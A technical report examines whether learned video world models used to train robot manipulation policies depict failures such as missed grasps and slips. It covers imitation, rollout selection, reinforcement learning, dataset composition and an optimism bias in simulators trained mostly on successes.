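# Generated robot videos as training data: do they show the failures a policy must learn from?

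## How are generated robot videos used to train a policy?

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, usually along with a plain-language instruction, into movements of the robot's arm and gripper. Most current policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and motor commands. Engineers then adjust the policy until similar images produce similar commands. Each recorded attempt is called a demonstration, and it usually shows the task going well because the policy is meant to copy it.

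The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes a policy as a conditional probability, p(actions | observation, instruction). The policy usually outputs actions in chunks, short runs of commands that the robot carries out before the policy processes a new image. Chunking keeps the motion coherent and slows the build-up of small errors.

Demonstrations take a lot of people's time because someone has to collect them by hand for every new task and setting, as *DREAMGEN* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out. Letting the robot practise on its own also takes people's time, because a person still has to reset the scene, watch the attempt and note how it ended, as *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes. Learning by trial and error on a real robot can take millions of interactions, some of them unsafe, according to *WMPO* (Zhu,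 Yan and colleagues, 2026).

Engineers have long used physics simulators to avoid this problem. They specify each object's shape, weight and surface by hand, and a program computes how it moves. These simulators model cloth and other soft objects poorly, and each real scene has to be reconstructed separately. A learned simulator instead uses a neural network, trained on a large set of recordings, to generate video of what would happen next. Researchers call it a world model, although Hou and colleagues also use that term for systems that predict an abstract state without generating images.

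Generating video takes computing time, but nobody has to stand next to the robot and put things back. Jang and colleagues used 1,500 graphics processors for 54 hours to produce 240,000 samples, or about 20 processor-minutes per sample.

### Two kinds of video model, and four ways to drop a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table and put it on a shelf. A text-conditioned model takes a photograph of the table and the sentence "put the cup on the shelf", and generates a video of an arm doing so. Hou and colleagues write this as p(video | image, instruction) and call the model passive. An action-conditioned model takes the photograph and a list of motor commands, and generates a video of what those commands would do. They write this as p(video | image, actions) and call the model controllable. Nvidia's DreamDojo is an action-conditioned model that turns motor controls into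 simulated images (The Decoder, *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*).

This difference determines what counts as a failure. If the commands close the gripper three centimetres to the left of the cup, an accurate action-conditioned simulator must show the gripper closing on air, and a video in which the cup rises is wrong. A text-conditioned model receives a sentence naming the desired outcome instead of those commands, so a video in which the cup stays on the table counts as a failure to follow the instruction.

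A robot putting a cup on a shelf can fail in several recurring ways, called failure modes. In a missed grasp, the gripper closes beside the cup. In a slip, the cup slides out of the gripper on the way up. In a collision, the arm or the cup hits the edge of the shelf. In a premature release, the gripper opens before the cup is over the shelf. These categories are useful for counting what goes wrong. A failure state is a particular situation from which the task will fail unless the robot corrects itself. For example, when the cup starts to slide in the gripper, the robot might still save it by tightening its grip or quickly returning it to the table. A cup broken on the floor is no longer in a failure state, because the robot can't correct the failure.

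### Imitating a generated video

The most direct way to train a policy on generated videos is to use them in place of demonstrations, as Jang and colleagues do with DreamGen.

The process starts with a text-conditioned video model that has learned general knowledge from internet footage. Engineers fine-tune the model on recordings of the robot in question, so that the arm in the video moves the way the real arm can. They then photograph the table, type an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and generate a video of the robot doing it. To get more videos, they move the cup, take another photograph and generate again. The videos don't include motor commands, which a policy needs to imitate them.

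The missing commands come from a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, which takes two frames and estimates the commands that would move the arm from one to the other. It learns from real recordings that include the true commands. Engineers apply it to the generated video step by step, and each estimate is called a pseudo-action. (A latent action model can serve a similar purpose without recorded commands, by inferring a compact code for whatever changed between two frames.) The policy then trains on the frames and their pseudo-actions as it would on demonstrations, either alone or mixed with real ones.

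If the video model happens to show the cup slipping, that failure can enter the training data, but it won't help the policy. Plain imitation treats every pseudo-action as a target to copy, so an unlabelled slip teaches the policy to let the cup slip. Builders therefore have good reason to keep failures out. Jang and colleagues check how well they have tuned a video model partly by its "instruction following", meaning whether the generated robot completes the task described in the sentence. A dropped cup scores zero on that measure. This is sensible if the aim is clean examples, but it also favours models that show success.

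Some missing failures are harder to notice because the generated video shows them as successes. For example, the gripper might close beside a cup, and the cup rises with it anyway. *CTRL-WORLD* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes similar hallucinations, in which an object snaps into the gripper without prior contact, and attributes them to simulators that work from a single camera view, where much of the contact is hidden. The inverse dynamics model may estimate the arm's movements in such a video correctly, because the arm did move that way. The resulting training pair then teaches the policy to pick up a cup by closing the gripper beside it, but on a real table the same commands produce a missed grasp.

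### Letting the policy act and keeping the successes

A different approach starts with a policy that already works to some degree and lets it act inside an action-conditioned simulator. The policy receives a real photograph of the table and outputs a chunk of commands, about one second's worth in Guo and colleagues' system. The simulator then generates the frames that should follow. The policy receives the last of these frames and outputs the next chunk, and the cycle repeats until the cup is on the shelf or time runs out. One complete attempt, real or generated, is called a rollout.

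Each generated frame becomes the basis for the next, so errors accumulate. To keep the scene consistent, Guo and colleagues also feed in a few earlier frames. They found that a policy tends to do the same thing from the same starting image, which leaves little to choose from. To get more variety, they reword the instruction or move the arm to another starting position.

Next, a person (or, in principle, a model) selects the rollouts in which the cup ends up on the shelf, and engineers fine-tune the policy on these alone. Guo and colleagues generated 400 rollouts per task and kept between 25 and 50.

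Failures can appear in these rollouts because the policy chooses its own actions and will sometimes take an off-expert action, a feasible action that differs from what the demonstrator did in that situation. If it grips the cup too near the rim, a good simulator shows the cup slipping, but the selection step then discards that rollout. Guo and colleagues discarded at least 350 of every 400 rollouts, so the policy never trained on whatever those contained. A failure can survive selection if the attempt still ends in success, as when the gripper misses, the arm backs off and the second try works. Such rollouts would be valuable training data, but the simulator has to generate both the miss and the recovery. Guo and colleagues report that real policies tend to keep retrying after a failed attempt and that their simulator sometimes does not reproduce this.

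Selecting by outcome can also leave many false successes in the training set, even when the simulator gets most failures right. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 400 rollouts would succeed in reality and 380 would fail, and that the simulator wrongly shows success in 5 per cent of the failing ones. A judge who keeps every rollout that looks successful would keep the 20 real successes and 19 false ones, so almost half of the training set would be wrong. Closer inspection would not help the judge, because the false successes also show the cup on the shelf.

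### Reinforcement learning inside the simulator

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts toward the actions that scored better. WMPO, the system of Zhu and colleagues, does this inside an action-conditioned simulator. The policy and simulator interact in the loop described above, but a model scores the rollouts instead of a person picking out the good ones by hand. Each rollout gets 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the update uses both kinds.

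For the judge, Zhu and colleagues train a small video classifier on real rollouts, using the final moments of successful attempts as positive examples and earlier moments, and any part of a failed attempt, as negative ones. *World-Gymnast* (2026) instead uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to check whether each rollout completed the task.

Both systems update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting image, which is hard to arrange with a real cup but trivial in a simulator. The method then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight put the cup on the shelf, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes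 the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Unlike imitation or selection, this method directly discourages whatever led to a slip, and nobody has to label the slip or know its cause. But the slip has to appear in the video. If the simulator shows one of the six failed attempts as a success, the group has three successes, and the value of that attempt goes from −0.6 to +1.3. Training then moves the policy toward the bad grip. If the simulator shows all eight attempts as successes, there is nothing to compare, so Zhu and colleagues discard such groups and sample new ones.

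The classifier that labels rollouts as successes or failures can also miss a failure. In WMPO, it counts a rollout as successful if any short clip in it looks enough like a completed task. It could therefore pass a rollout in which the robot releases a cup too early and the cup stands briefly on the edge of the shelf before tipping off. This may be rare in practice, since Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score above 0.95 on all their tasks (F1 combines false alarms and missed successes into one number, with 1 as perfect). But even a correct label describes only what happens in the video. If some odd nudge makes the simulator show a cup on the shelf where a real cup would fall, reinforcement learning has a fair chance, with enough updates, of finding that nudge and training the policy to repeat it.

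### What goes into the simulator

However the policy is trained, it learns from videos the simulator generates, and those depend on the recordings used to train the simulator. Zhu and colleagues first train their simulator on Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings, which they note consists mostly of successful attempts. They add that a simulator trained only on expert demonstrations cannot depict failures, so they also train theirs on rollouts from the policy itself. DROID, the collection that Guo and colleagues use, includes about 19,000 failures among its roughly 95,600 attempts, or about one in five, but they still found many failure modes that it does not cover.

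Mei and colleagues warn that when the recordings lack failures, the simulator may shift an object to where the gripper can reach it more easily, or predict that a grasp will hold when it would slip. They call this an optimistic bias. *WorldGuide* (2026), which deals with a simulator that predicts abstract features instead of images, calls a similar effect "success bias". This report uses "optimism bias" for both, meaning a tendency to predict success for actions that fail in reality.

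If a simulator is trained mostly on recordings of successes, do its rollouts still show the missed grasps, slips, collisions and premature releases that the same actions would cause on a real robot? If not, does a policy trained on those rollouts perform worse?

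## Why would a policy need to see failures at all?

If someone puts a cup on a shelf a hundred times without dropping it, it isn't obvious that a policy copying those demonstrations needs to see failures too. A perfect copy would only face situations the demonstrator had been in. It would never miss the cup, so it wouldn't need examples of what to do after a miss.

Real policies copy imperfectly, and each small error changes the next camera image. Suppose the policy stops the gripper a centimetre short of where the person would have stopped it. The next image then differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next command is less reliable and may take the gripper further off. A few steps later the gripper closes beside the cup. In every recording, the gripper lifted after it closed, so the policy lifts. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action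 Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a microwave door, where the gripper misses the handle but the arm continues the pulling motion and ends up oscillating in front of the closed door.

A policy's output partly determines its next input, so a mistake can change the inputs that follow. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one.

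### How quickly small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, and that the worst case grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned policy, π* is the expert it imitates, and T is the number of steps in the task. J is the expected total penalty for an attempt, where each step's penalty ranges from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (the worst possible). The per-step error ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. An engineer can estimate ε by testing the policy on demonstrations held back from training.

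Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 100. If each mistake lost only one step, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps. The bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much, out of a maximum of 100. A policy can reach this bound if all of its error falls on the first step, which is possible because ε is an average over the whole task. The policy then goes wrong on the first step in one attempt out of ten. If it never recovers, it loses all 100 steps of that attempt, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Spreading the same error evenly over the task gives an expected loss of about 4.9, still about fifty times the loss without compounding. A task of 200 steps would raise the bound to 40.

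The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it act. The expert then goes through the situations the policy got into and supplies the action that he or she would have taken in each. Engineers add these pairs to the demonstrations, train a new policy on everything and repeat. For a policy that has a small error in the situations it gets itself into, the bound is:

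J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is measured in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy nudges the cup a centimetre sideways, an expert needs perhaps one extra step, so u is about 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1. If the policy knocks the cup off the table and breaks it, no expert can help, so u is close to 100 and the bound is back at 10. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the mistakes being recoverable.

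The two results in the example are less comparable than they look, because an error of 0.001 on the expert's situations is weak evidence of the error on unfamiliar ones. DAgger's guarantee also adds a constant that doesn't grow with T but could easily exceed 0.1, so the example illustrates how errors grow better than it predicts their size. The guarantee further assumes unlimited samples in each round and a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks generally lack. Both bounds count an action as either matching the expert's or not, but an arm's commands are continuous and never match exactly. Chunking also reduces the number of decisions. At 16 commands per chunk, 100 commands take only seven decisions, although each is harder to get right.

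Ross and colleagues also tested the idea on two video games. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a policy trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were all much alike. With one lap of training data per DAgger round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained on an expert planner's play often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against an obstacle or getting past it from there. With DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

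The Mario policy lacked examples of Mario stuck against an obstacle, together with the button presses that get him out. It didn't need recordings of Mario dying. A robot policy likewise needs examples of a failure state followed by a good action, and videos of cups smashing on the floor would not supply them, however many there were.

A policy may also need to see the outcomes of its mistakes because it can't always avoid making them. Even a world-scale data set can't remove every difference between a person's hand and a gripper, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) deals with learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and only interaction with the environment can show which ones are serious. A gripper that holds a cup differently from a person's hand may do the task just as well, or may drop the cup every time.

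### Inventing the mistakes that good drivers don't make

Engineers ran into the problem about twenty years before DAgger. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained an early version on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person driving the van, with each camera image as the input and the person's steering as the target. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data would contain no examples of steering back to the middle after drifting away.

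Pomerleau used a program to create off-course examples, so nobody had to drive badly. The program shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of this training, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

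Nvidia later used the same remedy for the same reason. MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab*, a course page on miniature racing cars, quotes the company's explanation that a network trained only on a human driver's data would slowly drift off the road. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving system, added synthetic collisions and synthetic perturbations of the driver's path, so its training covered events to avoid as well as positions to recover from.

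ALVINN's method worked because geometry is enough to calculate what a camera a metre to the left would have recorded, and a simple rule gives the right steering. No comparable method exists for a cup slipping out of a gripper, because how it slips depends on friction, weight and where the fingers touched it, and the right correction depends on how far it has already slipped. A learned simulator could in principle provide these examples, but only if it generates the slip.

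### What failure data supply

For a policy that imitates generated videos, the useful part of a failure is the recovery, as long as engineers cut out the preceding mistake so the policy doesn't copy it. The same applies to recoveries in rollouts that were kept because they succeeded.

Corrections don't always help, though. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing a backpack and closing a box. They first fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained policy, on demonstrations. Adding DAgger-style human corrections raised success from 30 to 50 per cent on the backpack and from 35 to 40 per cent on the box, but on the bricks success fell from 35 to 15 per cent.

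Reinforcement learning needs failures because it learns from the contrast between better and worse attempts. Zhu and colleagues compare finished attempts within a group. Yang and colleagues avoid generating whole attempts, which they think most video simulators can't do reliably. Their simulator predicts the images that would follow one chunk of commands, and a second network, the value model, rates how promising each image is. The chunk's "advantage" is the average rating of the predicted images minus the rating of the current one.

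The policy then trains on both good and bad chunks, each labelled with its advantage. During rollouts, engineers prompt the policy with the highest label. A fumbled grasp therefore becomes an example of a low-advantage action instead of something to copy. With this method, the robot succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts on the bricks, 85 per cent on the backpack and 95 per cent on the box. RECAP, an earlier method that applies the labels to recorded attempts without a simulator, reached 50, 40 and 60 per cent.

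Failures are not sufficient on their own. Yang and colleagues tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that also penalises failed attempts, and it reached only 10, 35 and 10 per cent on the three tasks. On two of them, it did worse than imitating demonstrations.

The value model also needs failures in its training data. One way to train it is to have it predict, from successful recordings, what fraction of the task is complete in each image. This gives a smooth signal, but the model never learns what an attempt looks like when it is going wrong. It may rate an empty gripper above the shelf highly because the image resembles the late images of a successful attempt.

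Yang and colleagues therefore add temporal-difference learning, which trains the model's rating of each image towards a target y = r + γV(next image). V is the model's current rating, γ is a discount below 1, and r is +1 at the end of a success, −1 at the end of a failure and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.9, for example, the last image of a failed attempt gets a target of −1, the one before it about −0.9 and the one before that about −0.81. Images that sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure get ratings in between. The model thus learns roughly where an attempt starts to go wrong, which it couldn't learn from successes alone.

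In a separate set of comparisons, removing temporal-difference learning cut success on the brick task from 70 to 35 per cent. The robot picked up and placed bricks just as often, but the share it sorted correctly fell from 92 to 72 per cent. This is decent evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the comparison removes the failure data along with the learning rule. Reinforcement learning that scores only finished rollouts, like Zhu and colleagues', doesn't need such a value model, but it does need a reliable judge of success.

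Such a judge is one kind of failure detector. An automatic judge would also detect failures when engineers select rollouts for imitation, and a robot can use a detector to notice when something goes wrong as it works. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, built a detector for a world-action model, a policy that generates a short video of what should happen and then works out the commands to match. The detector compares each camera image with the generated image for that moment.

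Qin and colleagues trained the detector partly on complete rollouts, including failures, and partly on deliberate disturbances. They ran the same commands twice from the same simulated state, once unchanged and once with noise or altered scaling in the second half, and labelled the points at which the disturbed run had departed from the clean one. With thresholds set to give false alarms on 5 per cent of successful attempts, this detector caught 97.1 per cent of failed attempts, compared with 73.5 per cent for a detector fitted to successes alone.

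Failure data does not explain the whole difference. Two other detectors that trained on failures, but had no generated image to compare with, caught only 67.6 and 38.2 per cent. The gain seems to come from combining failure data with a generated image. The test may also have been small. All of these percentages fit a set of 34 failures, in which case the two main detectors caught 33 and 25 of them.

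### Can a policy do without them?

There are good reasons to leave failures out of a policy's training. Copying failed actions harms the policy, so failure data need labels, corrections or some other safeguard that successes don't. And policies trained almost entirely on successes can be very good. Qin and colleagues started from one that succeeds in 97.85 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Li and colleagues started from LingBot-VA, a world-action model that reaches 91.5 per cent on the easy setting of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and 90.2 per cent on the hard one.

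These numbers depend a lot on how closely the test resembles the training. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the surroundings and set-up of the same tasks, the first policy drops to 72.60 per cent. On a real robot, LingBot-VA succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts. These results are about what we would expect if the policies copy well but have learned little about what to do when something is out of place.

A defender of success-only training can argue that engineers could leave the policy unchanged and add a separate mechanism to handle recovery when an attempt goes wrong. Two systems from autumn 2026, FARE and FAVOR, test this approach.

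FARE, by Li and colleagues, deals with the robot that keeps pulling at a microwave handle it never grasped. LingBot-VA keeps a memory of earlier images and commands, and they argue that the failed part of this memory keeps leading it to the wrong actions. A separate model rates progress at each step. If the attempt stalls, the system generates three possible continuations: one with the full memory, one with the memory cut back to a point before the trouble, and one with no memory. It scores them on predicted progress, agreement with the current camera image and whether the arm moves, and the robot carries out the best.

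Success rose from 91.5 to 93.2 per cent on the easy setting and from 90.2 to 92.4 per cent on the hard one, about a fifth fewer failures on each. On the real robot, successes rose from 43 to 50 out of 60. That is encouraging, but with only 60 attempts on each side, the gap could be due to chance. When Li and colleagues ran the search at every decision instead of waiting for a stall, success on the easy setting fell to 91.0 per cent, slightly below the policy on its own.

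FARE is the better of the two results for the defender, since it needed no recovery demonstrations and no retraining of the policy. But it relies on the progress model to detect a stall, and it can only use movements the policy already produces. Those movements are probably enough after a missed grasp, because the robot only has to grasp again and the demonstrations show how, but a cup lying on its side may require a movement that no demonstration contains.

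Qin and colleagues built a system called FAVOR around their detector. When the detector raises an alarm, a vision-language model (which takes in images and text and produces text) compares the current camera image with the generated one and writes a short command such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". FAVOR gives the command's wording extra weight because the policy otherwise largely ignores instructions. The policy carries out the command and then returns to the original task.

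The gains were tiny, and either could be due to chance. On LIBERO, the success rate rose from 97.85 to 98.10 per cent, which means 76 failures instead of 86 in 4,000 attempts. On LIBERO-Plus, it rose from 72.60 to 72.98 per cent, or about six more successes in 1,698 attempts.

FAVOR's detector catches nearly all failures in its own test, but the full system prevents only about one in nine on LIBERO. Replanning alone after the same alarms prevented three of 86 failures there and none on LIBERO-Plus. Some alarms may come too late: Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the detector's score may rise only once the error is irreversible. Otherwise, the policy has most likely never learned what to do from the situations that trigger the alarm. FAVOR also still depends on failure data, because its detector trained on failures even though its policy did not.

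## Why do learned simulators leave failures out?

A failure can be left out at three points before a policy trains on it. The people who collect recordings may not keep recordings of it. The simulator may not learn which actions cause it. If the simulator does generate a video of it, engineers may throw the video away.

### What the recordings contain

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether simulators follow the actions they are given, attributes the problem to the training recordings, citing a "near-universal exclusion of failure trajectories from training corpora". That description is too strong for at least two well-known collections, which keep failed attempts but make them easy to leave out.

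For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people steered the same type of robot arm through everyday tasks in 564 scenes. After each attempt, the person marked whether it had succeeded. About 76,000 attempts succeeded and about 16,000, or roughly 17 per cent of the total, failed. The team released the failures but didn't count them towards the size of the collection.

Nvidia's Cosmos3-DROID (2026), a conversion of the same recordings to a newer file format, puts 57,639 successes in one folder and 14,268 failures in another. These totals are lower, perhaps because the original team missed 20 per cent of the episodes, according to DROID's documentation, when it copied the raw files for release. The failures come to about 69 hours of recordings, but they have only 52 different task labels, compared with 53,086 for the successes, so hardly any failed attempt seems to have its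 own written instruction. A text-conditioned simulator could therefore make little use of them, because it learns from pairs of sentences and videos, whereas an action-conditioned simulator needs only the commands and could learn from them.

In *BridgeData V2*, Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) combine 50,365 demonstrations with 9,731 attempts by a program that makes heavily randomised pick-and-place movements. They say the program fails frequently, and they included its attempts partly for learning methods that benefit from poor examples. The attempts cover only picking and placing, so they include no failures at opening drawers or folding cloth. The project page offers them as a separate download, so an engineer who wants clean demonstrations can skip them.

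*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million attempts by 22 types of robot. In some datasets people steered the robot, and in others scripts or learned policies controlled it, so the share of failures depends on what each laboratory recorded and kept. Zhu and colleagues describe the pool as mostly successful, which is plausible, but it could still contain many failures.

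### Predicting well without using the action

A simulator trained on failures may still not predict them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future camera images and gives each predicted situation a value that should be higher when the task is heading for success. Its official training data for LIBERO include 300 failures among 2,000 records. Xu and colleagues trained it further on those data, then gave it pairs of action sequences that started from the same situation, one that succeeded when executed and one that failed. The average value was 0.605 for the successes and 0.602 for the failures.

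In a separate check, they edited the commands in recordings of a two-armed robot by freezing them, reversing their order or setting both grippers to open. The reported changes in predicted value were all below 0.01. They didn't execute the edited commands, so this check shows that the edits barely affected the predicted value, but not that the model's predictions were wrong.

In *MiraBench*, Yang and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain such behaviour. They write a simulator's prediction as a product:

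p(video | scene, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, actions)

Here p_prior is the probability of a video given only the starting image. If the simulator learned from demonstrations, this probability is much higher for videos of success. p_residual adjusts the prediction for the actions. The sign ∝ means the products still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

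Suppose the prior gives success 95 per cent and failure 5 per cent, and the robot's commands multiply the odds of failure by four. The weights are then 0.95 for success and 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 for failure, so the simulator still shows success 83 per cent of the time (0.95 / 1.15). With an even prior, the same commands would produce failure 80 per cent of the time. With the 95 per cent prior, the commands would have to multiply the odds of failure by more than 19 to make failure the more likely outcome.

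The formula splits a prediction into a part that depends on the scene and a correction for the actions, which is possible for any prediction. The hypothesis is that training on successes leaves the correction too weak. The pilot study in *MiraBench* compares finished models without varying their training data, so it doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

### Why the data allow it

In their Proposition 1, Xu and colleagues show how a predictor could ignore actions without increasing its loss, or penalty. Each record i contains a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor f takes a situation and an action and outputs a score for success. The loss on each record depends only on that score and the true outcome.

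Now assume that each situation appears with only one action. There is then a rule π that gives the recorded action for every recorded situation, so aᵢ = π(xᵢ). The proposition is that for any predictor f, some predictor h that uses only the situation has exactly the same average loss. The proof takes four steps:

1. Define h(x) = f(x, π(x)). This predictor needs only the situation, because π supplies the action.
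2. On record i, its score is h(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)).
3. Since π(xᵢ) = aᵢ, that score equals f(xᵢ, aᵢ), which is the score f gives.
4. The two predictors give the same score on every record, so they have the same loss on every record and the same average loss.

Suppose every recording of a certain mug shows the gripper closing around its middle and the mug ending up on the shelf. A predictor could learn that a grip around the middle holds, or just that this mug ends up on the shelf. Both fit every recording, and they lead to different predictions only for grips that no recording shows, such as one three centimetres to the left.

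The proof also holds for records of failures. If the robot always grips a greasy glass the same way and always drops it, a predictor can learn that greasy glasses fall, again without using the action. This may be partly why the 300 failures helped Cosmos Policy so little.

The proposition shows only that a fit that ignores the action exists, not that a real network arrives at it. Xu and colleagues point out that a network uses the same parameters for all situations, so what it learns from one mug may carry over to another. A policy with some randomness may also take different actions in the same situation, which breaks the proposition's assumption. And the proof concerns a predictor of success or failure, whereas a simulator has to generate a whole video.

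Taken literally, the assumption also holds for nearly every real dataset, because two camera images almost never match exactly. This includes datasets that teach a network a great deal about actions. It is more useful to ask how often similar situations appear with different actions and different outcomes.

The large collections cover different actions fairly well. During DROID's collection, a computer picked each task at random from a list for the current scene, and Walke and colleagues also recorded many tasks in each scene. A simulator that ignored the commands would therefore often send the arm to the wrong place. But the attempts usually succeed, whatever the task, so a simulator could learn that the arm goes where the commands send it without learning that a weak grip drops a cup.

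Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They measured how often the model gives a random success a higher value than a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. After further training on the official data, the model scored 0.88 when the altered commands made the arm overshoot the object, but only 0.45 when the grip was too weak and 0.41 when the wrist was tilted. An overshoot is visible in the arm's path, whereas a weak grip matters only through the contact between the fingers and the object. The overshoot score is imprecise because it comes from just 33 failures, but the difference is large.

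Pooling data from many robots may further weaken the link between commands and outcomes. O'Neill and colleagues didn't align the robots' coordinate systems when they trained policies on their collection, so the same command could produce very different motions on different robots. A simulator trained on unaligned commands would have to identify the robot from the image to predict how it will move.

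### How little there is to gain

Even when the recordings contain the right information, learning it may reduce a simulator's training penalty only slightly. One common penalty is log loss, which equals −ln p, where p is the probability the simulator gave to what happened. It is measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

Suppose 98 per cent of recorded episodes succeed, and a predictor always gives success a probability of 0.98. Its penalty is −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.020 on each success and −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91 on each failure, so the average is:

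0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.91 ≈ 0.098 nats per episode

A perfect predictor has a penalty of zero, so learning exactly which episodes fail, and why, can reduce the penalty by at most 0.098 nats per episode. If half the episodes failed, the best constant guess would be 0.5, with a penalty of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 nats, and the possible reduction would be about seven times as large.

The real collections are less imbalanced than this example. With DROID's 17 per cent of failures, the possible reduction in loss is about 0.46 nats, and with the 15 per cent in the LIBERO data it is about 0.42. Imbalance alone therefore doesn't explain Cosmos Policy's insensitivity well. But a predictor may achieve part of that reduction from the scene alone if some tasks or starting positions fail more often than others. It couldn't if every situation appeared twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action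 that fails. Xu and colleagues prove that a predictor without access to the action would then have an average loss of at least 0.693.

The outcome may also take up very little of the image. In Nvidia's version of DROID, each frame is 640 × 360, or 230,400 pixels, and a cup might cover 2,000 of them. If the simulator shows the cup in the gripper when it should be on the table, it gets about 4,000 pixels wrong, counting both places, or 1.7 per cent of the frame. If 2 per cent of episodes fail and the mistake affects the last third of each, it accounts for roughly 0.01 per cent of all the pixels in the training set. These numbers are only illustrative. Many simulators train on compressed versions of images, and a completely wrong pixel adds more to the loss than a slightly wrong one. Still, a network can probably reduce its loss more by improving textures and lighting than by getting the cup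 right.

### What engineers discard

Even if the simulator does show the cup slipping, engineers who want examples for imitation will probably reject the video, as Guo and colleagues did with most of their rollouts. It is hard to say how many failures this removes, since a rollout might also be rejected for being garbled or unfinished.

Improving the simulator doesn't add failures to such a training set. A more accurate simulator turns some false successes into visible failures, which the engineers then discard. The policy benefits because it has fewer wrong examples to copy.

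Engineers also choose between simulators, often by the visual quality of their videos. On a test set of successful demonstrations, this does not penalise a simulator for showing success every time, because success is always the correct outcome. In *MiraBench*, Yang and colleagues argue that no measure of visual quality can distinguish a simulator that follows actions from one that generates plausible successes whatever the actions. That claim is too strong if the test set includes recorded failures, because a frame-by-frame comparison would then penalise a cup in the wrong place, if only slightly.

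### Could it just be a bad simulator?

A sceptic could attribute the missing failures to more ordinary faults. The network may be too small, or it may have learned inaccurate physics. Contact between gripper and object may be too blurred to predict, or small errors may build up over a rollout.

Model size is probably not the main problem. Yang and colleagues found that larger models don't reliably follow actions better. Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed only the data and kept the network and its training objective the same. They added demonstrations replayed with altered actions, along with the true outcomes. Before this, the model gave about 80 per cent of failing action sequences a value above 0.5, which they count as predicting success. Afterwards, the figure was between 30 and 43 per cent in four separately trained models, so the network was evidently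 large enough to represent failures. However, the share of successful sequences that the main model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31 to 38 per cent.

The generated images improved less than the values. On 49 failures caused by a tilted wrist, the share with a success-like value fell from 94 to 24 per cent, but the share with success-like images fell only from 100 to 82 per cent. The model often gave an action a failure-like value but still generated images that looked more like a success. Limited capacity or poor physics may well contribute to this mismatch.

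Poor physics can't be ruled out as a cause. It could make good grips slip as well as bad grips hold, and the model made errors in both directions, rating 31 per cent of successes as failures even before the new data. The results for particular kinds of failure are more informative. With the new data, the score for telling successes from failures rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, so the model could learn about grip strength once it had examples. For commands that made the gripper oscillate during contact, the score stayed at chance (0.52 before, 0.51 after). The new data included 32 of these failures and 56 weak grips, so a shortage of examples may not fully explain the difference. Poor physics or blurred contact is a reasonable guess for the rest.

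Blurred contact can also make the success prior matter more. If the image doesn't show whether the fingers are holding the cup, the simulator's best prediction is what usually follows in the recordings, where the cup rises. Guo and colleagues attribute some false grasps to single-camera views with this ambiguity.

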